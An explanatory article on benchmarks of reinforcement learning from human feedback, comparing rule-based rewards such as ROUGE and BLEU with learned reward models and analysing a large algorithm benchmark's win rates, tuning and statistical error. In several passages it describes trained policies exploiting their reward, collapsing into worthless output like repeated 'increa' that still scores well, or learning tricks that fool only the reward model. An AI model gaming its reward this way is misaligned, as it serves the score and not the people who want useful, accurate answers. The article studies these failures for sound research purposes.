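# Rule-based and learned rewards in benchmarks of reinforcement learning from human feedback

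## What does an RLHF benchmark compare, and how does each kind of reward score an answer?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A language model first learns to predict the next word of a text, and developers then usually fine-tune it on examples of the task they care about. Both stages teach the model to imitate, which works badly when many different answers would be acceptable and some of the human examples are poor, as in summarising or giving advice. In RLHF, people compare answers, developers turn the comparisons into a numerical score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that its answers score higher. The model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the study of how a system can improve its choices by trial and reward. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement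 Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as to recent machine learning.

A benchmark of RLHF trains the same starting model with several algorithms and ranks the finished models, so that a developer can pick an algorithm without repeating the work. Each training run needs a reward, which the designers of the benchmark choose. They can use a fixed program, such as one that counts the words an answer shares with a human-written text, or a second neural network that has learned from human comparisons. If the order of the algorithms changes with the reward, a developer who uses a different reward cannot rely on the benchmark's ranking.

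### From supervised model to trained policy

Benchmarks still rely on the OpenAI pipeline that Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Their data came from TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"), a collection of Reddit posts with short summaries written by the posters themselves. After filtering, 123,169 posts remained, each with a summary of 24 to 48 tokens (words or pieces of words).

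Training began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learned to predict the human summaries token by token. The resulting SFT model generated many of the summaries that people later compared, supplied the initial weights for both the policy and the reward model, and was a baseline in the evaluation.

The team then collected preference data by showing paid labelers pairs of summaries of the same post and asking them to pick the better one. The summaries came from several sources, including the current policy, the SFT model and the original human author. The team told the labelers to judge how faithfully a summary conveys the post to someone who can read only the summary. The published dataset holds 64,832 of these comparisons. The team then trained a reward model to predict the labelers' choices.

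In the last stage the policy writes a summary of a post, the reward model scores the whole summary, and the algorithm changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring summaries more likely. The quantity it tries to raise is slightly different from the reward model's score:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. The policy gives that answer probability π(y|x), and the SFT model gives it probability π_SFT(y|x). The logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities, averaged over the policy's own answers, is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the SFT model. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving.

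Suppose that an answer receives a reward of 1 and that the policy has become about 55 times as likely as the SFT model to write it. Over a 30-token summary, a 14 per cent rise in the probability of each token is enough to produce that ratio. The penalty is β times the natural logarithm of 55, or about 4β. With β at 0.05, the penalty is 0.2 and the total is 0.8. With β at 0.3, the penalty is 1.2 and the total is −0.2, which is lower than the total of 0 for an answer that receives no reward and whose probability training has not changed.

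Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from producing only one kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. The reward model's scores are estimates based on a finite set of comparisons, and they become less reliable as answers differ more from those in that set.

Labelers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained with this pipeline to human-written ones 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for summaries from a supervised model ten times its size.

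It is also easy to get wrong. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt it in the open with another family of models, Pythia, and listed more than twenty details that affect the outcome in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. Many of these details look trivial. For example, texts in a batch must have equal length, so programmers pad the short ones, and a common shortcut is to use the model's end-of-text marker as the padding symbol. Training code ignores padding, so the model then gets no practice in ending a summary and often runs on without stopping. If one algorithm's code had this fault, a benchmark would report a difference in answer length, and perhaps in quality, that the algorithm did not cause. Most of the work in a fair comparison is therefore keeping everything except the algorithm the same.

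### What the algorithms do with a reward

The largest side-by-side comparison so far, by Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, sorts its algorithms into three families.

Policy-gradient methods, which come from classical reinforcement learning, make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring answers less probable. REINFORCE, the simplest, weights each update by the reward. These updates are noisy, so a common variant first subtracts a baseline from the reward, roughly the expected reward for that prompt. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Stiennon and colleagues used, trains another network to estimate the expected reward and clips each update to limit how far the policy moves in one step. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not need this extra network. It samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts their mean reward as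 the baseline, and usually divides the result by the spread of the rewards.

Direct preference methods train on pairs of answers and need no separate reward model in the loss. The best known, direct preference optimisation (DPO), rests on a piece of algebra. For any reward r, the policy that maximises the objective above is the SFT model's distribution with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and the whole rescaled to sum to one. Turned round, this gives the reward in terms of the policy:

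r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)] + a term that depends only on x

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two answers' rewards. DPO puts that difference into the loss normally used to train a reward model and trains the policy directly. Huang and colleagues point out that computing the log-ratio recovers an implicit reward from any DPO-trained policy. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) also learns from pairs but targets a fixed gap between the two log-ratios, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) instead learns from single answers, each labelled thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

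Sampling methods are simpler still. In best-of-N cloning, the policy generates N answers to a prompt, the reward scores them, and the policy learns to imitate the highest-scoring one. Rejection sampling optimisation also generates many candidates, then discards the less preferred ones and trains on the rest.

In its original form, DPO does not require choosing a reward, because it learns from a fixed file of human comparisons. The DPO in Spangher and colleagues' benchmark is online, meaning it gathers new preferences during training from answers the policy has just written. People cannot label pairs that quickly, so the program scores both answers with the benchmark's reward, marks the higher-scoring one as preferred and passes the pair to the DPO loss. Online DPO therefore depends on the reward just as PPO does, but its loss uses only the order of the two scores, while PPO and REINFORCE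 also use their size.

### Training, filtering and evaluating

The training reward is the reward used to update the model. A benchmark can also use a reward at two other points, and a reader who overlooks them may misread the ranking.

Algorithms are sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, so researchers train each one many times and must choose which runs to report. Spangher and colleagues tried three values for each of three settings, which makes 27 combinations per algorithm and task, and kept the best runs. As a first filter, they used a combination of the reward and ROUGE-LSum, a text-overlap score.

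The final ranking needs an evaluation score. To produce it, Spangher and colleagues used a judge model with 7 billion parameters, larger than the 2-billion-parameter learned reward model used in training. The judge compared each finished policy with the SFT model on 200 prompts. The win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's.

If one reward is used for all of these steps, the benchmark measures how well each algorithm raises that reward, even by exploiting its flaws. Adding a separate judge at the end is an improvement, but it can only assess the runs that reach it. If one of the 27 runs produces excellent summaries in unusual words, an overlap filter will discard it, and the final comparison will use a run from the same algorithm that the judge scores lower.

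*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) separates the reward from the algorithm more cleanly, by keeping the algorithm constant and changing the reward. The team trained three base models with GRPO, using either a learned reward model of 8 billion parameters or the text-overlap score BLEU as the reward. For two of the base models, they also used random numbers as a control. They evaluated the trained models on four outside benchmarks of instruction following. The team had also used BLEU to select the 5,000 hardest training prompts, which might favour the BLEU-trained models, so they repeated the reward-model run on prompts selected by the reward model and got similar performance.

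Readers also need to know the opponent to interpret a win rate. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to compare the policy's summaries with human-written ones. Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI chat model, judge the same comparison. In Spangher and colleagues' benchmark, the opponent is the SFT model. A win rate of 60 per cent means something different in each case, so only the ranking of algorithms within each benchmark is suitable for comparison across benchmarks.

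### Rewards written as rules

A rule-based reward is a program that anyone can run by hand on a short answer. The simplest is exact match, which extracts the final answer from the model's text, compares it with a stored correct answer, and returns 1 if they agree and 0 otherwise. The comparison is the main difficulty, since a naive program will treat "0.5" and "1/2" as different answers. A verifier is a reward that decides whether an answer is correct, either by rules or with a model.

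Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, separates training against a program from RLHF proper, in which a model learns taste from a learned reward model. Rewards of the first kind include unit tests for code, exact-match checks and the F1 score, which gives partial credit. The distinction is less clear in benchmarks, where a rule can stand in for human preference on tasks that have no single correct answer. Exact match is unsuitable for these tasks. Two people almost never write the same summary, for example, so almost every answer would score 0 and the algorithm could not tell them apart. Designers therefore use graded measures of overlap with a reference, a text that a person or a strong model has written for the same prompt.

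For summaries the standard measures are those of Lin, in *ROUGE*, a package that took part in a 2004 evaluation of summarising systems. Its simplest member, ROUGE-N, counts n-grams, runs of n consecutive words, and gives the fraction of the reference's n-grams that also occur in the candidate. ROUGE-L relies on the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a reference of m words and a candidate of n words:

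recall = LCS / m

precision = LCS / n

ROUGE-L = (1 + b²) · recall · precision / (recall + b² · precision)

Lin writes the weight b as β, which is unrelated to the β in the KL penalty. With b = 1, recall and precision count equally and the formula simplifies to 2 · LCS / (m + n).

In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". The candidate "police kill the gunman" shares three words with it in order and scores 3/4, while "the gunman kill police" shares only "the gunman" in order and scores 2/4. Matching words in order therefore distinguishes two candidates that a count of two-word runs would rate equally, since the only run each shares with the reference is "the gunman". Lin also notes the limitation that "the gunman police killed" scores 2/4 too, because the LCS can include "the gunman" or "police killed" but not both.

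Longer texts need a summary-level version. For each sentence of the reference, it collects the words matched by any sentence of the candidate. If one candidate sentence matches the first and second words of a five-word reference sentence, and another matches the first, third and fifth, together they match four of the five words.

The weight b has a consequence for training. In the evaluations for which Lin built the package, b was so large that only recall counted. Extra words can never lower recall: the LCS stays the same or grows, and m is fixed. That does little harm when the summaries have a set length. As a training reward it would pay a policy to write more and more. Counting precision equally removes some of the incentive, and designers can add an explicit length penalty, such as

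reward = ROUGE-L − λ · max(0, n − L)

where L is the number of words allowed and λ the price of each word beyond it. Other shapes are possible, a sharp cut-off for example. Spangher and colleagues combine ROUGE with a length penalty for their rule-based reward but do not print its formula, which is a pity, since L and λ decide how much a policy can gain by being terse.

BLEU, a measure from machine translation, starts from precision. As Chang and colleagues set it out,

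BLEU = BP · exp(Σ wₙ log pₙ)

with n running from 1 to 4. Each pₙ is the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference, and the weights wₙ are normally a quarter each, which makes the exponential a geometric mean. An n-gram earns credit only as often as it occurs in the reference, so a candidate cannot score by repeating "the". Precision alone would reward very short answers made of safe phrases. The brevity penalty BP deals with this: it equals 1 when the candidate's length c exceeds the reference's length r, and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise. An eight-word answer to a ten-word reference keeps about 78 per cent of its score. BLEU thus has a built-in charge for brevity, where recall-based ROUGE needs an added charge for length.

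ROUGE and BLEU can both use several references at once. ROUGE takes the best score against any one reference, while BLEU credits each n-gram up to the highest number of times it appears in any one reference. Both also take little compute. Chang and colleagues found that scoring with BLEU was up to 48 times faster than scoring with their 8-billion-parameter reward model. Unlike a learned reward model, however, both measures need a reference for every training prompt.

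### Rewards learned from comparisons

To build a learned reward model, Stiennon and colleagues took the SFT model and added a small layer that outputs one number instead of predicting the next word. The network reads the post followed by the summary. According to Huang and colleagues, the layer produces a value at every token, but the code uses only the value at the end-of-text marker, when the network has processed the whole summary. The earlier values are almost always negative and mean little by themselves. In one of their examples, the value is −4.87 at the first token, stays below zero for nearly the whole summary, and ends at 0.65, the reward.

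No labeler ever supplied a number like 0.65. People said only which of two summaries was better, and the link from comparisons to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of contests. It assigns each competitor a positive strength s and sets the probability that i beats j at sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ). If one writes each strength as an exponential, s = exp(r), and divides top and bottom by exp(rᵢ), the probability becomes

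P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ))) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Training adjusts the network so that it gives high probability to the choices people made, by minimising, over all pairs in the data,

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

The loss is about 0.69 when the two scores are equal. It approaches zero as the preferred answer's score rises further above the rejected answer's, and it grows almost in proportion to the gap when the rejected answer scores higher. Training therefore changes the network's weights most for pairs the network ranks in the wrong order, and hardly at all for pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

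The loss depends only on the difference between scores. Adding 10 to every score would change no probability, so the zero point is arbitrary, and a single score can't be read as good or bad on its own. Stiennon and colleagues chose a zero point by shifting the outputs after training so that the human reference summaries average zero. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model, notes that such scores have no shared zero across datasets and should not be used to rank one dataset against another.

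The same recipe shows that learned rewards and rules can be combined. Its RLHF stage uses no human labels of its own. It trains against an open reward model and adds a linear length penalty, which lowers the score of an over-long answer only when that score is positive. The position of zero therefore matters here. Adding a positive constant to every score would leave the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged, but long answers whose scores rose from negative to positive would then incur the penalty.

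### Two summaries of one post

Imagine a post in which a student explains that a roommate has moved out owing three months' rent and has stopped replying to messages. The student wonders whether to go to court. The post's author added this summary, which is the reference:

"My roommate left without paying rent. Should I sue him?"

A policy produces two candidates.

Summary A: "My roommate left after paying rent. Should I thank him?"

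Summary B: "My flatmate moved out and still owes me rent. Is it worth suing him?"

Summary A is false, while Summary B describes the situation correctly in different words. The rule-based reward here is ROUGE-L with b = 1, minus 0.02 for every word beyond twelve. Summary A has ten words, like the reference, and shares eight of them in order: "my roommate left", "paying rent", "should I" and "him". Its ROUGE-L is 2 · 8 / (10 + 10) = 0.80. Summary B has fourteen words and shares three, "my", "rent" and "him", so its ROUGE-L is 2 · 3 / (10 + 14) = 0.25. It is two words over the limit, which reduces its reward by 0.04 to 0.21.

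For the learned reward, suppose a reward model gives A a score of −0.4 and B a score of 1.1.

| | Summary A (false) | Summary B (true) |
|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 10 | 14 |
| Words shared in order with the reference | 8 | 3 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Length penalty | 0 | 0.04 |
| Rule-based reward | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| Reward-model score (invented) | −0.4 | 1.1 |

The reward-model scores differ by 1.5, and σ(1.5) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)), or about 0.82. The reward model therefore predicts that a labeler would choose Summary B about 82 times in 100. During training on this pair, the loss would be 0.20 if the labeler had chosen B and 1.70 if the labeler had chosen A. In the second case, the next update would push the two scores towards each other.

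The rule ranks A far ahead because it counts matching words and gives each of them the same weight. Replacing "without" by "after" reverses the meaning of the sentence and costs one match in ten, exactly what it would cost to replace "my" by "the". "Flatmate" earns nothing for meaning the same as "roommate", nor does "still owes me rent" for meaning the same as "left without paying". The length penalty widens the gap, since B needs more words to say its piece. A different overlap measure would not help. Ignoring punctuation, BLEU gives A about 0.39, and it gives B zero, because B has no two consecutive words in common with the reference. (The software that Chang and colleagues used smooths such zeros into small positive numbers.)

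The reward model takes the post as input, including the three months of unpaid rent, but no reference. It was also trained on the choices of labelers who were told to judge faithfulness to the post, so a summary that turns a debt into a payment resembles many that they rejected. This doesn't guarantee the right order, because the network learned whatever features of the text best predicted the labelers' choices, which may or may not include accuracy. If the labelers had tended to pick short, fluent summaries without checking them, the reward model could well have put A first.

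The two rewards would train the policy in opposite directions. If GRPO sampled these two summaries as its group, the overlap rule would score A above the group's mean and B below it, so the policy would become more likely to write A, the false summary. With the reward model's scores, it would become more likely to write B. Online DPO would receive A labelled as the preferred summary under the overlap rule and B under the reward model, and best-of-N cloning would train the policy to copy whichever summary scored higher.

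## What did the largest side-by-side benchmark find?

The two rewards in the roommate example disagreed about one pair of summaries. To learn whether such disagreements produce a rank reversal, where changing the reward swaps the order of two algorithms, researchers have to train many algorithms on both kinds of reward. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) used only learned reward models, and they name ROUGE and BLEU among the rewards they did not explore. They argued that PPO is needlessly complicated for fine-tuning a language model, and REINFORCE with a baseline beat it on every combination of model and data they tried.

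Spangher and colleagues aimed to extend that study. A 2024 workshop version, *Back-to-Basics Revisited*, covered sixteen algorithms and included ROUGE in its evaluation metrics. The full benchmark appeared in November 2025 and includes some runs trained on a ROUGE-based rule and others trained on learned reward models.

### Design and tuning

Every run starts from a 2-billion-parameter Google Gemma model fine-tuned for the task. On TL;DR, the summarisation task, Spangher and colleagues trained each algorithm twice, once against a learned reward model of the same size and once against the rule based on ROUGE. The other task uses Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, about 112,000 pairs of AI-written replies in which annotators marked the one they preferred. The team considered ROUGE unnatural for dialogue and trained only against a reward model there, so the two kinds of reward can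 be compared only on summarisation.

The project took more than 3,500 training runs and 30,000 hours on Google's TPU chips. For each algorithm, the team tried learning rates of 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, KL penalty weights of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3, and a few values of one setting specific to the algorithm, such as the number of candidates in best-of-N cloning or the group size in GRPO. They chose the ranges after consulting the algorithms' inventors.

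The benchmark's main strength is that it tuned every method equally. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) showed how much this can matter in another branch of reinforcement learning, where policies for robots and video games learn from recorded data. Across 49 datasets, one well-known algorithm overtook another once both were properly tuned, so a benchmark that ran each algorithm on its default settings could have ranked them in the opposite order.

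A grid of three values per setting is coarse, and the published results suggest that it was also too narrow. Spangher and colleagues list the best settings of sixteen algorithms in each of the three training set-ups. The best learning rate is 10⁻⁷, the lowest on the grid, in 33 of these 48 entries, and 10⁻⁵ in none. A better rate may therefore lie below the grid, and an algorithm that needs one would rank lower than it deserves. Omi and colleagues checked their own sweep for this problem and found that their strongest runs were hardly more likely than the others to lie near an edge.

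Another nine entries give a best learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is not on the stated grid. Spangher and colleagues also conclude that the best runs tend to use a weak KL penalty, but the 48 entries are spread almost evenly across the three penalty weights, with 17 at the lowest, 16 at the middle and 15 at the highest.

The paper also gives inconsistent counts of its algorithms, with seventeen in the abstract, sixteen in the introduction and eighteen rows in the table of win rates. The grid accounts for only about 1,400 runs, and the team does not explain the other 2,100 or so. Those runs would be valuable if they were repeats with new random seeds, but the published results include no measure of variation between seeds.

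The DPO settings are harder to copy, because the best β listed for both summarisation set-ups is 0. In the standard DPO loss, β multiplies the whole difference between the two log-ratios, so with β at 0 the loss is a constant 0.69 and the model learns nothing. The benchmark's β must therefore be defined differently. Spangher and colleagues describe it as a weight for staying close to the SFT model but do not give the loss that contains it.

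### Collapsed outputs and the first filter

Some runs earned high rewards with worthless text. Spangher and colleagues warn of mode collapse, in which a policy keeps giving the same output, and they print samples of bad behaviour. One policy responds to a post about a troubled relationship only by repeating the fragment "increa". Another reduces a long complaint about misprinted phone numbers to the letter "A". The team does not say which algorithm or reward produced these samples, or how the samples scored.

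Collapse is a good reason not to pick runs by reward alone. The ROUGE score in the team's first filter gives some protection, because a string of "increa" shares no words with any reference summary. Spangher and colleagues do not state how they weighted the parts of the filter, or whether they kept ROUGE for the dialogue task.

### The win rates

The final table gives each policy's win rate against the SFT model according to two scorers, one with 2 billion parameters (2B) and the 7-billion-parameter judge (7B). The only 2B reward models described in the paper are the ones used in training, so the 2B columns probably show how much each policy raised its own training reward.

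| Algorithm | TL;DR, 2B scorer | Dialogue, 2B scorer | TL;DR, 7B judge | Dialogue, 7B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | 66% | 48% | 69% | 51% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 66% | 64% | 69% | 69% |
| GRPO | 65% | 63% | 75% | 68% |
| Best-of-N cloning | 64% | 52% | 68% | 58% |
| DPO | 62% | 67% | 69% | 69% |
| GPO | 61% | 46% | 64% | 49% |
| REINFORCE | 60% | 62% | 64% | 67% |
| Rejection sampling optimisation | 58% | 61% | 61% | 66% |
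| DRO | 58% | 52% | 61% | 58% |
| PPO | 54% | 57% | 58% | 59% |
| KTO | 52% | 56% | 57% | 59% |
| PCL | 41% | 42% | 45% | 45% |
| DQN | 32% | 36% | 35% | 42% |

General preference optimisation (GPO) is a family of losses that includes DPO and IPO as special cases. Direct reward optimisation (DRO) learns from single answers, each with a score. Path consistency learning (PCL) and deep Q-networks (DQN) come from older reinforcement learning, where DQN became known for playing Atari games. The five algorithms left out of the table all fall between 43 and 59 per cent.

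In the abstract, Spangher and colleagues name IPO, DPO, Reinforce, GRPO and Best-of-N as "consistently top-performing". If "Reinforce" means the version with a baseline, these are the top five on TL;DR, whichever scorer is used. On the dialogue task, best-of-N cloning ties for ninth place and IPO comes thirteenth of eighteen, while plain REINFORCE and rejection sampling optimisation replace them in the top five. The IPO policy had a win rate of 48 per cent on this task under the 2B scorer, no better than the model it started from. Only REINFORCE with baseline, GRPO and DPO are near the top on both tasks.

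A rank correlation makes the same comparison for the whole table. Spearman's version starts from the difference d between an algorithm's ranks in two columns:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two orders are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Spangher and colleagues do not report it, but it can be calculated from the ranks in their table. On TL;DR, the two scorers' rankings of the eighteen algorithms have a correlation of 0.98, with squared rank differences that add up to 17.5. Under the 2B scorer, the rankings on the two tasks have a correlation of 0.65, with squared differences that add up to 338. IPO, GPO and best-of-N cloning account for more than two-thirds of that total. Under the 7B judge, the correlation between the two tasks is 0.71.

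The algorithms' ranking hardly changed with a different scorer but changed a good deal with a different task. The first result is weaker than it looks because both scorers are learned models, apparently from the same family, and they judged the same finished policies. The correlation of 0.98 shows that the ranking stays nearly the same under a larger scorer of the same kind, but not what would happen if the algorithms had trained on a different reward.

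Ahmadian and colleagues' results support part of the task effect. They had GPT-4 judge policies trained on the same two datasets, and DPO finished last of eight entries on TL;DR but fourth on dialogue with both base models. Their DPO learned from a fixed set of comparisons, which may explain why it did worse than PPO on TL;DR while Spangher and colleagues' online DPO did better than PPO. Their results do not support the fall of best-of-N cloning between tasks. A similar method, which also imitates the best of several samples, beat REINFORCE with baseline on both tasks when it drew four samples per prompt. Spangher and colleagues' best dialogue run of best-of-N cloning drew two.

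Rankings vary less across the four columns at the bottom of the table than at the top. PCL and DQN rank seventeenth and eighteenth in every column and always do worse than the SFT model.

### Sampling error

A win rate on 200 prompts is an estimate of the win rate on all the prompts the 200 might have come from. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of such a proportion, for a win rate p and n prompts, as

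SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

IPO's 66 per cent on TL;DR has a standard error of 3.35 points. A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 6.6 points, each way, so the true figure could plausibly be from 59 to 73 per cent.

Spangher and colleagues chose 200 prompts to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, but they do not say how large. By the usual formula, it takes about 194 prompts to distinguish a true win rate of 60 per cent from 50 per cent. The sample is therefore big enough to show that a policy with a clear advantage beats the SFT model.

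Ranking two algorithms requires a larger gap, because both win rates are uncertain. Assuming they are independent, the standard error of their difference is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), and an algorithm must be 9 to 10 points behind IPO before the gap exceeds its 95 per cent margin. On TL;DR under the 2B scorer, nine algorithms are within 8 points of the lead, down to DRO and rejection sampling optimisation at 58 per cent. PPO, 12 points behind, is the first clearly outside the group.

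When two models answer the same questions, Miller recommends instead subtracting their scores question by question and computing the standard error of the differences. This cancels out the variation they share, since some posts are easy for every policy to summarise better than the SFT model does. If the prompt-level results of two algorithms had a correlation of 0.5, the margin on their difference would shrink to about 7 points and the leading group would shrink from nine algorithms to seven. The actual correlation is unknown because Spangher and colleagues publish only totals. In one of Miller's worked examples, with 198 questions and a single answer to each, a test can reliably detect only differences of 13 points or more. Sampling ten answers to each question lowers this threshold to 7.5 points.

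Eighteen algorithms also make 153 pairs, and some will differ widely by luck alone. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, corrected for this when comparing DPO with nineteen variants, each trained five times. The best variant scored 4.1 points higher than plain DPO on a test of 1,319 school mathematics problems, but the gap was not statistically significant after the correction. Several places in Spangher and colleagues' top five depend on smaller gaps, measured on far fewer prompts.

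More prompts would not remove the other source of chance, which is that two training runs with identical settings but different random seeds produce different policies. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that test prompts are repeated measurements of one trained policy, so an interval computed from them applies to that policy and cannot replace repeated training.

How much seed variation adds to the margin of error depends on the experiment. Li's scores for a 1.5-billion-parameter model had standard deviations across seeds of 0.2 to 2.3 points, depending on the algorithm. Verma found much more variation, enough that it takes about 16 runs per algorithm to establish a gain of 5 points and about a hundred to establish a gain of 2. At the conventional 5 per cent significance and 80 per cent power, those run counts correspond to a standard deviation of about 5 points.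 A standard deviation across seeds of 2 points would widen the margin on IPO's 66 per cent from ±6.6 to ±7.6, and one of 5 points would widen it to about ±12.

IPO fell from 66 to 48 per cent between the tasks, a drop of 3.7 standard errors if prompts are the only source of chance variation. If the random seed also shifts each run's result by about 5 points, the drop is 2.1 standard errors. That is weaker evidence of a real difference, especially because IPO's drop was the largest among eighteen algorithms, and the largest of many drops is more likely to be this big by chance. A second dialogue run with another seed would help show whether IPO is badly suited to dialogue or had an unlucky run.

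### Judge error

Spangher and colleagues put the accuracy of their judge at 70 per cent and say only that this makes the results uncertain. One can work out how uncertain under a simple assumption. Let t be the share of prompts on which people would prefer the trained policy. Let q₁ be the probability that the judge agrees with people when they prefer the policy, and q₀ the same probability when they prefer the SFT model. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the expected result as

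reported rate = (q₀ + q₁ − 1) · t + (1 − q₀)

If the judge errs at random and agrees with people 70 per cent of the time, whichever response they prefer, the reported win rate is 0.3 + 0.4t, where t is the share of prompts on which people prefer the policy. A policy that people preferred on every prompt would get a reported win rate of 70 per cent, and one they never preferred would get 30 per cent.

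These errors do not change the expected order of the algorithms, because a higher t always gives a higher reported rate, but they do shrink the differences. A true gap of 10 points between two algorithms is reported as 4, while the sampling error stays about the same. The sample of 200 prompts also looks less adequate, because if detection needs a reported rate of about 60 per cent, people would have to prefer the policy on 75 per cent of prompts.

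The 7B judge gave GRPO 150 wins out of 200 (75 per cent) on TL;DR, although the formula's expected maximum is 140. Chance could explain the excess, since a policy with a true win rate of 100 per cent would win 150 or more about 7 times in 100. But the formula also implies true win rates of 97.5 per cent for IPO, DPO and REINFORCE with baseline, and 95 per cent for best-of-N cloning. It is hard to believe that people would choose these policies' summaries over the SFT model's on nearly every post.

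More likely, the judge's errors are not random, or its accuracy on these pairs is not 70 per cent. Spangher and colleagues do not say which comparisons they used to measure that accuracy. If most were between responses of similar quality, the judge may be more accurate when comparing a well-trained policy with the SFT model. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, warn that model judges can also make systematic errors. Here, the training reward and the judge are both Gemma models, so they may favour the same responses. If so, the judge would choose the trained policy's responses more often than people would.

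The table is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. The 7B judge gave a higher win rate than the 2B scorer in 35 of 36 comparisons (eighteen algorithms on two tasks) and an equal one in the other, with an average difference of about 4 points. If the policies had learned tricks that worked only on the 2B reward model, the judge should have given them lower win rates. Either the policies really improved or the two models make some of the same mistakes.

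Systematic errors are more dangerous to a ranking than random ones because they can favour particular algorithms. In Ahmadian and colleagues' dialogue experiments, the DPO policy's replies averaged 104 tokens and the PPO policy's averaged 16. A judge that favours long answers would raise DPO's ranking and lower PPO's regardless of the quality of their replies. Spangher and colleagues do not report the lengths of their policies' answers, so readers cannot check for this bias.

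Statistical corrections for the judge's errors need human judgements, and with a judge this weak they add little to what those judgements show alone. Suppose the judge reports a 60 per cent win rate for a policy over the SFT model on 200 prompts, and people and the judge both compare the two models' answers on another 200. Lee and colleagues estimate q₀ and q₁ from the second set and solve their formula for t. If the judge is 70 per cent accurate, this gives a win rate of 75 per cent, with a margin of about ±23 points. Prediction-powered inference, one of the methods that Chen and colleagues analyse, subtracts the average difference between the judge's verdicts and people's, which reduces the margin to about ±10. The 200 human judgements alone would give 75 per cent ±6. Even with the best weighting and unlimited verdicts from the judge, the margin would shrink only to ±5.6.

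### The rule-trained models

Spangher and colleagues calculated win rates only for policies trained on learned reward models. For policies trained on rule-based rewards, they plotted the test-set metrics of the best runs in a figure but gave no table of numbers. Readers can therefore calculate how much the ranking changes with the scorer or the task, but not with the training reward.

The closest thing to a comparison is a remark that the win rates show "rough agreement with the ROUGE ordering", with best-of-N cloning, GRPO, REINFORCE with baseline, DPO and IPO among the leaders. Some of that agreement comes from the method, because ROUGE scores helped determine which runs the judge evaluated. For policies trained on the rule-based reward, this selection counted ROUGE twice, once as part of the reward and once separately.

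On TL;DR, 11 of the 16 listed algorithms have different best settings under the rule than under the reward model. The best KL weight changes for ten of them, rising for six and falling for four, and the best learning rate changes for six. If the off-grid value of 5 × 10⁻⁷ is a misprint for 10⁻⁷, the count falls to 10. A developer who tuned algorithms on one reward and reused the settings with the other would often get less than their best performance, and could see rankings reverse because of the tuning alone. Spangher and colleagues avoided this by repeating the whole sweep for each reward.

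The count does not show that the reward caused the changes. The best settings for 12 of the 16 algorithms also differ between the two tasks, even though both use a learned reward model. When several of the 27 combinations perform about equally well, a new random seed can change which one ranks first. Five algorithms have the same best settings under both rewards, and of these, only REINFORCE with baseline ranks near the top.

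The missing comparison would have taken little extra work. The team already had the rule-trained policies, a judge, a fixed opponent and 200 prompts. Running the best rule-trained policy of each algorithm through the same test would have required 3,600 more verdicts and added a column to compare with the others.

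## Which kind of reward agrees better with human preferences?

Spangher and colleagues published no win rates for their rule-trained policies, so the evidence on this question comes from other studies. Some researchers take pairs of texts that people have voted on and compute a reward's agreement rate, the share of pairs in which the text people preferred also gets the higher reward. Others train one policy on each reward and ask people, or a judge model, to compare the results. Learned reward models do better in most of these studies. Their lead was wide when overlap scores were computed against a single, often mediocre reference. In 2025 Chang and colleagues narrowed it to about three points by using references from strong language models, although other teams' training experiments have found a wider gap.

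### How often people agree with each other

Random guesses would match human preferences on half of all pairs. The upper limit is well below 100 per cent, because people disagree with one another. Stiennon and colleagues measured agreement on pairs of summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter SFT model. Labelers agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73 per cent, a difference within the sampling error. These labelers were unusually well prepared. The team trained them on shared examples, answered their questions in a chat room and dismissed those who did worst.

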